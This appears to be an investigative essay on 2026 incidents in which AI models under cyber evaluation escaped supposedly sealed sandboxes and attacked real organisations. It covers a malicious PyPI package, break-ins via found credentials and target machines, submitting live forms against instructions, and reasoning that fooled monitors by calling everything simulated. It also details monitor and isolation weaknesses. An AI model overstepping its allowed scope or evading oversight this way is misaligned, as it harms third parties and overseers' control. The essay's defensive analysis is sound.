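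It is still unclear what the setting was and who should have changed it. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. Irregular says controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. The environment may therefore have been normally online, and somebody had to switch the connection off for tests that customers expected to run offline. Forgetting to do so could expose any customer's model. This is a guess, though it would fit Lahav's remark about "specific tests".

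Nevo partly blamed Anthropic for the PyPI incident. He told Globes that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 instructions that Irregular couldn't see, and that these misled the model about its environment. Anthropic agrees that its prompt was wrong about internet access. That error could explain why Mythos 5 misread what it found, but it didn't open the internet connection. The problem also wasn't limited to Anthropic, since OpenAI's models had instructions saying they were offline too.

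Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving so fast that they weren't taking the time to do things well. Her explanation is compatible with Lahav's, since a tester's deadlines depend partly on when its customers want to release a model. But time pressure explains a mistake in one rushed test better than it explains open connections in tests run months apart. Either one setting stayed wrong from January until July, or Irregular made similar mistakes more than once.

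### Was it really a single scenario?

Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different fictional scenario. This conflicts with Irregular's statement that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", if that statement covers everything that happened.

It works better as a description of what the developers had in common. OpenAI and Google both reported a fictional target that shared its name with something real. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's breach happened in the same Irregular evaluation that led to Anthropic's. Irregular also says different models attacked the overlooked domain. Other developers' models might have reached the real company's site before Opus 4.7 did, which could explain why it found accounts there with names like "ctf". Meta's statement has too little detail to show whether its model attempted this scenario.

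The shared name cannot explain Anthropic's other three incidents. It played no part in Mythos 5's decision to publish a malicious package, and the research model and the early Opus 4.6 looked elsewhere because they had lost their targets. Irregular's September explanation, that one environment had one configuration error, is much easier to reconcile with Anthropic's account because several scenarios can use the same network rules.

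The Claude models got online in different ways. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection, while the research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through target machines that were online. Mythos 5 used credentials it had found inside the environment. A single open boundary around the whole network could explain the direct connection and the online targets. It is less clear how it would explain Mythos 5's route, unless the credentials gave access to a machine that should also have been offline. Checking this would require Irregular's configuration records from January to July.

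A smaller mismatch involves credentials. Irregular's post mentions one instance of a model finding credentials on another site, but press accounts of Google's tests describe two runs that used credentials from public repositories. The post may describe only one of those runs, or a different case.

### How many incidents were there?

Irregular has not said how many customers were affected. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asking the firm whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only ones. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then.

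A week later, Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular said, more accurately, that the timing let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. A firm may have good reason to let a customer speak first, but Irregular could have done that without implying that every affected customer already had.

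In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's claim that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", arguing that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate. That seems right, and it matters most to the organisations whose systems the models entered, because they need to know what happened to them whatever the cause. Woodward also noted that Irregular's assurance that it found no breach of a customer's systems covers only the developers, and that an outside reader could not check anything in the post. Irregular did not respond to The Record's questions about the post.

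Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward saw a contradiction between Irregular's talk of one underlying issue and its reference to many incidents at multiple organisations. But that reference concerns internet access in testing generally, so it could include AISI's case. He also argued that Irregular gives three incompatible causes for the name clash: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that a domain is registered after the scenario is designed. Oversight and obscurity are compatible, because people are more likely to overlook an obscure domain, and Irregular mentions new domains as a future risk. The Record also says that Irregular's post did not state whether affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular says there that it ensured they were.

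The strongest complaint is still that Irregular hasn't given a total number of incidents. Its only figure is that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it doesn't say how many simulations it ran. The developers' disclosures add up to nine organisations whose systems a model broke into: four for Anthropic (counting one for January), three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. If the company with the shared name is on all four lists, the total falls to six. Neither total includes the other systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package or any undisclosed incidents.

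AISI gave a fuller account of its own incident. It reported the number and nature of the events, named the models, gave detection times and committed to an independent review. As a public body, AISI doesn't have to protect commercial customers as Irregular does. But Irregular could probably have published the total numbers of runs and affected organisations without identifying anyone.

### Is it a mistake to rely on one specialist firm?

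The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) described the incidents as a story about "a single point of failure" in model testing, which is accurate for this fault. Four separate testing firms would not necessarily have caused less harm, since they would have had four networks to configure and could have misconfigured several. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. AISI, which also runs its own environment, fared worse. Neither case shows whether a typical alternative to Irregular would be safer.

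Sharing a tester means that one error can affect several developers' models at once, but also that one discovery can help all of them. Anthropic's notice to Irregular led to warnings for OpenAI, Meta and Google within days. If each developer had used a different firm with its own fault, Anthropic's search might have encouraged the others to look, but they wouldn't have learned from it that their own tests were affected.

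The skill needed to build elaborate cyber tests is also scarce, and Nevo told Globes that Irregular had only 50 employees. Working with several developers lets a small team see how different models attack the same kind of system. Sequoia, an investor in the firm, says this work gives Irregular "unprecedented access". Nevo says the company lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them grew stronger. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the clients were satisfied with Irregular's security, because they may have had few alternatives.

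The best argument for using the same firm is probably that it makes results comparable. If models from four developers attack the same fictional company with the same tools and time limit, differences in their scores are more likely to come from the models than from the tests. Irregular runs a baseline model alongside the one due for release for a similar reason. The fault may not have distorted the scores much if it really affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. But a model that spends hours attacking somebody else's website is no longer taking the same test as one that stays on its target.

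An evaluator could, however, keep tests comparable without sharing network controls between customers. It could use the same scenario and scoring for every developer but run each developer's tests in a separate environment with its own egress controls. If it copied those environments from one template, they would all have the template's mistakes, so it would still have to check each one. That takes time, and Irregular usually has two or three days for the whole test.

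## Why did months pass before anyone noticed?

The earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic's other three incidents began in April and were discovered on July 24. The company had the evidence all along in its transcripts, which recorded the models' commands. In one transcript, Opus 4.7 had written that it was looking at a real website.

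Irregular says the attacks went unnoticed because they were rare, came late in long runs and appeared in logs full of attacks that were part of the tests. This explains well how someone reading the logs could miss them, but not as well why nobody noticed the open internet connection, which is much easier to detect than an attack.

### An attack among attacks

Models in a cyber evaluation are expected to scan other machines and try stolen passwords, which would be a sign of trouble on an ordinary company network. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of the models' legitimate offensive actions. To separate a permitted attack from a forbidden one, a monitor has to account for how the particular evaluation works, because the two commands may differ only in the address they target.

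A human reading the transcripts would also have trouble noticing the problem. These scenarios include invented companies with their own staff and documents, so an unfamiliar website doesn't stand out. A reviewer who believed the environment was offline would have had the same reason as the model to think the website was part of the exercise.

The attacks were harder to find because of where they fell in the runs, usually after hundreds of turns, according to Irregular. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1,816 and lost access to the company's systems roughly 150 actions later. Anyone who read only the first 1,800 actions would have seen a model attacking its assigned target. The Mythos 5 run fits Irregular's description less well. That model was online by action 30 and had settled on its plan to publish a malicious package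 by action 69, more than 1,300 actions before it published the package. A reviewer who read only the start of that transcript could have caught the plan before the model carried it out.

Reading every transcript in full isn't practical. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 test transcripts and says that many of the institute's transcripts are the equivalent of dozens of pages long. Even at an average of twenty pages each, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would come to about 2.8 million pages. Irregular calls manual review insufficient but necessary.

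### How false alarms swamp real ones

Automated monitors can scan everything, but when what they look for is very rare, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose an evaluator carries out 100,000 runs, and in 10 of them the model attacks a real system. A monitor catches 95% of such attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. On average, it will raise 9.5 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of the alarms a reviewer checks will be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one run in 10,500.

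A 1% error rate is also high for a monitor that judges each command separately. If it wrongly flagged 1% of commands, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of 200-turn runs.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found this in a related area, where automated monitors check its training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

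The number of alarms only partly explains the delay, though. The thousand alarms would come from 100,000 runs. A test of 5,000 runs would produce about 50, and if each took half an hour to check, a small team could finish the 25 hours of work within Irregular's usual two or three days. But nobody seems to have had a monitor that accurate for this kind of test.

### How a rare failure becomes likely

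Irregular's figure is fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but an incident can still be likely if the firm runs enough of them. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. After 30,000 runs it is about 95%.

At the same rate, a pre-release test of 3,000 runs at Irregular would have a 26% chance of an incident, and the firm repeats such tests for several developers and many models. Because the fault stayed open for months, a model was probably going to attack somebody. The true figure could be lower, because Irregular gave only an upper limit. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but four of the runs Anthropic found were attempts at the same evaluation and reached the same real company. Clustering like this means that more batches of tests have no incidents, but any batch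 that has one is likely to have several.

Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one incident. This rate can't be used to check Irregular's, because the two measure different things. Irregular's covers "advanced simulations", a category it does not define, apparently across all its customers. Anthropic's covers its own cyber evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it doesn't say how many of them used Irregular's environment. Irregular also does not explain what it counts as an incident and may include failed attempts, while Anthropic's six are runs in which Claude broke into an outside organisation's systems. Adding the January run wouldn't make the rates comparable, because it came from a batch outside the 141,006 and Anthropic has not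 published the size of that batch.

The most useful rate for judging the danger would be the share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked someone, but neither company has given it. If many of the runs in these totals were properly offline, that share was higher than the published rates.

### Watching the network instead

An evaluator could have looked for unexpected internet connections, which are simpler to detect than a forbidden attack. In an environment that should be offline, no machine should connect to a public internet address except to reach the model itself, and the evaluator knows that address in advance. An alarm on any other outside connection would work without anyone having to interpret the model's intentions or know anything about the scenario.

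In the example of 100,000 runs, such a rule would flag all 10 attacks if it covered every route out. It would also flag runs in which the model went online and did nothing harmful. These wouldn't be false alarms, because each would reveal the same open connection. The evaluator might get several such warnings before the first attack, and would need only one to find the fault. Ordinary software often contacts outside servers by itself, for example to check for updates, so the rule might flag a run before the model did anything unusual.

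The rule has to cover the whole environment, including the target machines. The research model got online by sending its traffic through its targets, so an alarm on only the agent's own machine could have missed it. The rule also has to be based on real traffic, because a web address in a transcript may belong to a simulated company and doesn't prove that anything reached the internet.

A more serious limitation is that someone has to specify which tests should be offline, because the rule is useless for tests that need internet access. If the alarm used the same settings that had wrongly left the connection open, it would treat the traffic as permitted and not go off. It would have helped Anthropic and Irregular only if its list of offline tests had matched what the customer expected.

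Irregular says that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers, and that few tools protect third parties from a capable attacker inside a test. That may be true of tools that interpret behaviour, but blocking outgoing traffic is an ordinary precaution. Anthropic's own computing clusters blocked it by default as part of the security work the company began in April. A firm that blocks outgoing traffic can also log every attempted connection. In its July report, Anthropic accepted that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and said that monitoring evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

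Other simple signals were available. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, so an alarm for repeated failed attempts to quit would have pointed a reviewer to that run without any analysis of its hacking.

### What Anthropic checked before July

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests finished.

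Sampling soon reveals a common problem, such as a broken target in a tenth of all runs, but it can easily miss a handful of incidents among more than a hundred thousand. Anthropic's August post doesn't give the size of its sample. A random 1% of transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs now known, and a random 10% would have had about a 52% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the automated reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident.

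A review after the fact comes too late to stop the attack it finds, but it can prevent later ones. If Anthropic had found the January run within a few weeks and traced the open connection, Irregular could have closed it before the incidents in April and May.

### How Anthropic eventually found the incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents.

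Some of these runs had been in the files since April, and Anthropic found them in about a day once it looked for internet access. This is the best evidence that the difficulty of finding them was not the main cause of the delay. Anthropic had presumably not looked before because it believed the environment was offline.

Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to read. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the January incident when it scanned them. It might not have gone back through its files so soon if it hadn't been preparing for an outside investigator.

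Anthropic then expanded its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents that do part of a task for another agent). A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

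The search found the known incidents again, which is a useful but limited check on the method because the researchers already knew what those transcripts looked like. A transcript with no visible trace of a connection would not have reached the second stage, which relied on Claude's judgement. The search was still much more systematic than the one in July.

Anthropic separately reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Irregular was therefore not the only organisation whose test environments differed from what people expected.

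Anthropic's September finding of no further break-ins of "similar or worse severity" did not mean that Claude had otherwise behaved properly online. In October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which it considered much less serious. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, one model exploited a flaw in a university's online scientific tool to run commands on the server, and another submitted a form on a live website despite instructions to stop before that step. In another run, a model filled in a police tip form with invented information, which was marked as spam and went no further. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. These cases came from a review that had expanded beyond cyber evaluations and was still going on. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits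 During Internal Tests*, reported that such behaviour had occurred in both tests and internal use.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The results mostly support Irregular's complaint that tools that look for attacks are poorly suited to hacking tests.

Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers that protect its released models in cyber evaluations, because they flag so much. They would have blocked all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the tests. When researchers ran them on the transcripts, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions, probably because these described an offensive hacking exercise. When the researchers scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript,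 including many from before the model had reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session.

Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it happens. If it blocks one, the model gets the reason and can try something else. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have stopped both attacks. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

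One kind of after-the-fact monitor would have missed one of the incidents. New monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents did best. Anthropic says they run during a test and look for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When a monitor flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says these monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Like the network rule, they look for a breach of the test's boundary, so they can ignore most of the hacking inside it.

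Asianet Newsable reports that in Anthropic's tests, the company's detection and blocking tools also stopped all of the cases disclosed in October. Both results are encouraging, but they come from behaviour that Anthropic already knew about, so they are evidence about the 95% in the example above rather than the 1%. Anthropic has called the new monitors reliable but has not published how often they interrupt a run in which nothing is wrong. A tester with two or three days to finish thousands of runs would want that figure.

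### Why the victims did not raise the alarm

The organisations under attack could have noticed before the testers did. When Anthropic published its report on July 30, it had reached two of the three it then knew about, and neither had detected the activity. This isn't very surprising, because Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and an organisation with those weaknesses may not watch its logs closely either.

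PyPI's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but the account behind it used a disposable email address, so PyPI had little reason to connect the package with an AI company's test. Anthropic told PyPI where the package had come from only after finding the incident in its own transcripts.

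## How can a sealed test environment be checked before and during a run?

Until July 2026, Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test environment was offline, and Anthropic told the models so in its prompts. Like a contract clause or a network diagram, the prompts described how the environment was meant to be set up. Testers can show that an environment is isolated only by trying to get out of it and failing.

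An evaluator needs to read the network settings and also test the machines, because either check alone can miss a connection. Reading the settings is better than trusting a description of them. But a firewall, which permits or refuses network traffic, may have a rule that blocks everything while one machine reaches the internet through a second connection that the rule doesn't cover. Trying to connect from that machine would reveal the problem. Tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to try, however, so even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that the environment is sealed.

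According to the SC Media commentary on testing contracts, companies that hire people to hack their systems already know how to list targets, exclude systems and agree on when to stop. All of this depends on the environment behaving as both parties think it does. Anthropic accepted in July that carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

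### Testing the boundary

The evaluator should block all outgoing traffic except the connection to the model's API, because a list of forbidden destinations would have to cover the whole internet. The block should sit on equipment outside the sandbox, because an agent that gains administrator rights on a machine can change any rule stored there. This precaution worked at first in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says one of its agents took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the company's outbound network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent then found another way around them.

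The block has to cover the target machines and both IPv4 and IPv6. It also has to cover the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into addresses, because a machine that can look up outside names can send out small amounts of data in the lookups. Many developers' APIs can search the web or fetch pages for a model. The evaluator should switch those features off, because they would give an offline agent internet access through an approved address.

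The evaluator should keep API keys outside the environment, where a relay can add the key to each request before forwarding it to the developer. An agent that had the key could call the model from somewhere else, where nobody was monitoring it. The evaluator should also search the machines' files for other credentials that work on real systems and remove them, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found inside the environment.

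The next step is to try to connect to the outside from every machine in the environment, including the targets, because two of the Claude models got online through them. The tests on each machine should cover several kinds of connection, by hostname and by IP address, and use any credentials an agent could find there. A server that the evaluator owns is a good destination because its log gives independent evidence of whether anything arrived.

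A failed connection can also mean that the test script is broken. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the same script on a machine with a working internet connection and confirm that it connects. The harness can then withhold the task from the model until every connection attempt from inside the sandbox has failed, and save the results in the run record.

These checks would add little time to testing. If the attempts took 20 seconds, they would add about 28 hours of machine time to a batch of 5,000 runs, but evaluators carry out many runs at once, so each run would start only 20 seconds later. By comparison, the seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems each lasted at least ten hours.

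A pass shows only how the environment behaved at the time of the test. The evaluator should repeat the test after any change, such as a new target machine, a software update or an edited network rule. Environments can also change during a run. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 changed a network address itself. The evaluator could catch a route that opened after the start by repeating the connection attempts every few minutes, and end the run if one succeeds.

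### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

An evaluator can avoid some name collisions by using web addresses that nobody can register. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, reserved four endings for such addresses in a 1999 document called RFC 2606: .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. Under a later standard, RFC 6761 (2013), a DNS server that receives a lookup for a .test name should by default answer that the name doesn't exist and should not pass the lookup on to the wider internet. The evaluator can run its own DNS server inside the environment and give .test names to the simulated machines.

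RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, example.net and example.org. They are safe to use in documents but poor choices for a hacking target, because example.com leads to a real web page.

RFC 5737 (2010) reserves three blocks of 256 IP addresses each for documentation, and traffic to them should not appear on the public internet. If a fictional company's files need to list public addresses, the evaluator can take them from these blocks, and an agent that tries to connect to one should reach nobody. The simulated machines can use private addresses, which the public internet doesn't route either.

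The drawback of a .test address is that it makes a company's website look like part of a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. An evaluator that wants an ordinary-looking address could register the domain itself and keep it for as long as anyone uses the scenario, which would stop a stranger from owning that exact address.

Neither remedy protects a real company that shares the fictional target's name but has a different address. Opus 4.7 searched for anything that belonged to its fictional target, and Gemini searched the web for its target's name. A background check therefore has to cover the name as well as the domain, including close spellings, other domain endings and public code repositories.

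A name check done when engineers write the scenario can also go out of date. Irregular now says evaluators need to recheck names before each run, because people constantly create new domains. A script could look up every fictional name shortly before a batch begins and hold the batch if someone has registered one. The script would have to run outside the sandbox, since a sealed machine can't look up new registrations.

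### What Anthropic asks of its partners

On August 31, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, but they don't apply to customers using released models with safeguards on. Anthropic singles out these tests partly because the safeguards are off. It also says that hacking challenges encourage a model to persist and work around obstacles, and that partners run them many thousands of times, so even unusual behaviour is likely to turn up.

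#### Verified isolation

By default, the environment must have no internet access except the connection to the model's API, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. This requirement addresses the fault behind the four incidents. But a partner could meet it with one check at the start of an evaluation that contains thousands of runs. If the software creates new machines for each run, checking every run is safer. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the agreed scope.

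#### Supervised probing of the sandbox

Before testing begins, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds, and people must watch closely. Anthropic wants this done without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, because an escape would otherwise cause the harm the exercise is meant to prevent.

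It helps to use the model under test because it may find a route out that earlier models and human engineers missed, so last month's model failing to get out is weak evidence that a new one will fail too. Anthropic also wants partners to run the check at length, since a short trial could easily miss a route that the model finds once in a thousand attempts, and the model could then find it during a large batch.

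#### Proof that the task is solvable

Partners must confirm that a challenge can be solved in principle. Anthropic says that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to go outside the test's scope.

OpenAI had a similar problem in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. It gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online, but the agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. After sealing the environment, a partner should therefore prove that the challenge can still be solved.

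Testers can prove that a challenge is solvable inside the sealed environment by running a reference solution, in which a script or a person retrieves the flag from there. This check might have exposed a problem with Mythos 5's challenge. If the designers intended the agent to publish a package, the challenge needed a simulated package registry, and a reference solution would have failed without one.

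A target that worked at the start of a run may fail partway through, so the harness should keep checking that it responds and end the run when it doesn't.

#### Scope phrased as instructions

Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

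If a model is told that it has no internet access, a mistake in setting up the environment can make that statement false. A model that then reaches a website has a reason to conclude that the website is fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies whatever the machines can do, so a model that reaches a website can tell that it has gone too far.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that such an instruction would probably have stopped Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes follow-up questioning in which the early Opus 4.6 said 79% of the time that the real system was a target built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that it was real but still part of the exercise. A general instruction to attack only machines in scope might not have stopped a model that treated this machine as in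 scope. A list of exact addresses would have left less room for error.

#### Live monitoring that ends a run

Partners must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a run, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. If the run goes outside that scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise.

Ending the run is safer than blocking one action and letting the agent continue. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with the auto mode safeguard in place, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. Suppose a monitor catches each harmful attempt 95% of the time and its errors are independent. An agent that makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the monitor ends the run the first time it catches something, that chance falls to 5%, because the agent can succeed only if the monitor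 misses its first attempt.

The model's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested an after-the-fact monitor that would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and results, the figure rose to about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it caused. An evaluator should therefore score the actions both with and without the reasoning, and stop the run if either version raises an alarm.

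### Giving the agent a way to stop

Anthropic's August list doesn't include a working way for the agent to quit, although the early Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit are a good reason to include one.

The evaluator can give the agent a single command that takes a reason and ends the run. Before each batch, the evaluator should run a script that issues the command and confirm that the machines shut down. The prompt should say that the agent may use the command without penalty if the task is broken. In replays, this permission was enough to make Anthropic's research model quit soon after it found its target missing.

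A model that can choose to end a run might give up on a hard task and look less capable than it is. Evaluators can limit this by counting these exits separately from ordinary failures, reading the model's stated reasons, and repeating runs in which the task was working. They already need to do something similar for runs that end because a machine breaks.

### Which controls would have stopped which incident?

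Proper isolation, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents, is only one of these controls. The ratings below are inferences from the published accounts and replay experiments, and nobody has tested them by repeating the original runs.

| Control | Opus 4.7: company with the same name | Mythos 5: malicious package | Research model: missing target | Early Opus 4.6: failed exit |
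|---|---|---|---|---|
| All egress blocked, with connection tests from every machine | Probably | Probably, if the tests used the credentials in the environment | Probably | Probably |
| API keys kept outside | No | No | No | No |
| Name checks, including similar names | Probably | No | No | No |
| Supervised probing of the sandbox | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Proof that the task is solvable | Unlikely | Possibly | Only if repeated during the run | Only if repeated during the run |
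| Scope written as instructions | Probably | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Live monitoring that ends the run | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Working exit for the agent | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |

The connection tests and the supervised probing would both have revealed the open internet connection before the incidents. The connection tests should come first because they take fewer resources and need no judgement. Probing is more useful for finding routes that an engineer wouldn't think of. Live monitoring would have acted only after the model was online. Its rating is based largely on Anthropic's statement that its new monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

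Keeping API keys outside the test environment would not have stopped any of the incidents, since none involved a stolen model key, but it is still worth doing to guard against such theft. Name checks would have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident and might have prevented those at OpenAI and Google, which involved fictional targets with real names.

The ratings for scope depend heavily on the model. An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether a new model will respond to instructions as Opus 4.7 did or as Mythos 5 did, so it can't rely on a prompt instead of a network block.

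### When the configuration is right and a model still gets out

The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI's own research environment, with no outside tester involved. OpenAI had separated that environment from the public internet but let its agents download software packages from an internal service, JFrog's Artifactory. Agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, reached the internet through it and later broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had told JFrog about the flaw and that JFrog had confirmed a fix.

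Irregular's environment had an open path to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. The SC Media commentary is right that these are different kinds of failure. A simple connection test would have found Irregular's fault, but OpenAI's environment could have passed it because its network controls refused direct connections.

Every service an agent can use is therefore a possible way out, even if it sits inside the boundary. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access to the package service. It also relays the view that microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate each workload, make escape substantially harder but not impossible. Stronger virtual machines wouldn't necessarily have helped here, because the agents got out through the service. If a test needs only a few known packages, the evaluator could copy them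 into the environment beforehand and remove the service.

By late May, agents had already used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5, made several fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents were on the internet again through a separate flaw. OpenAI detected the new suspicious activity on July 19.

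These events support two of the controls already described. A rule that ends a run automatically would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call. Supervised probing after the July 5 fixes might have found the remaining flaw before thousands of commands from ordinary test runs exposed it, though a limited trial might also have missed it.

In-house hosting let OpenAI inspect and change everything, but the agents still got out. This doesn't show that outside hosting is as safe, because two cases can't establish which arrangement fails more often.

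A sandbox that has contained a well-behaved model may not have faced a serious escape attempt. None of the Claude production models that Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of the incident, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic made the simulated weaknesses easy to exploit, so the experiment measured the models' willingness to attack more than their skill.

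### How other guidance compares

On October 16, 2026, three US government agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. These are the closest official counterpart to Anthropic's list. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

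According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend permitting only approved network destinations and sending that traffic through a monitored gateway. They tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should use AI for this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. Anthropic's second sandbox serves a similar purpose.

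The agencies go further on several points. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave one another messages across runs through a shared service. They suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that an agent has no reason to touch and that raise an alarm if it does. They also advise operators to keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach and to have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails. Anthropic's list requires a monitor but doesn't specify what should happen if it fails. Without such a policy, a partner could finish a batch without noticing that it was unmonitored.

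Anthropic is more specific about the test itself. Neither summary of the government document mentions confirming that a task is solvable or wording the prompt as instructions. Guidance that covers many kinds of agents can reasonably omit these checks, but a firm running hacking challenges would still need both.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general advice on incident response, examine how logging should change, and bring organisations together to discuss how to monitor and contain agents.

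In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga points out that the agencies' monitoring advice lists the model, harness, machine and network but leaves out accounts and access tokens. He sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in wider monitoring. But the Mythos 5 incident supports his point, because the model got online with credentials found in the environment. An evaluator could put an alarm on every credential in the environment and end a run when the agent uses one outside the exercise.

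As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Irregular had published the white paper it promised in August, which was also meant to discuss standards for internet access. The August post makes some useful commitments, including a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and agreeing on it with customers. But it describes Irregular's new containment measures only as "new and robust protocols" and gives no test that a customer could repeat.

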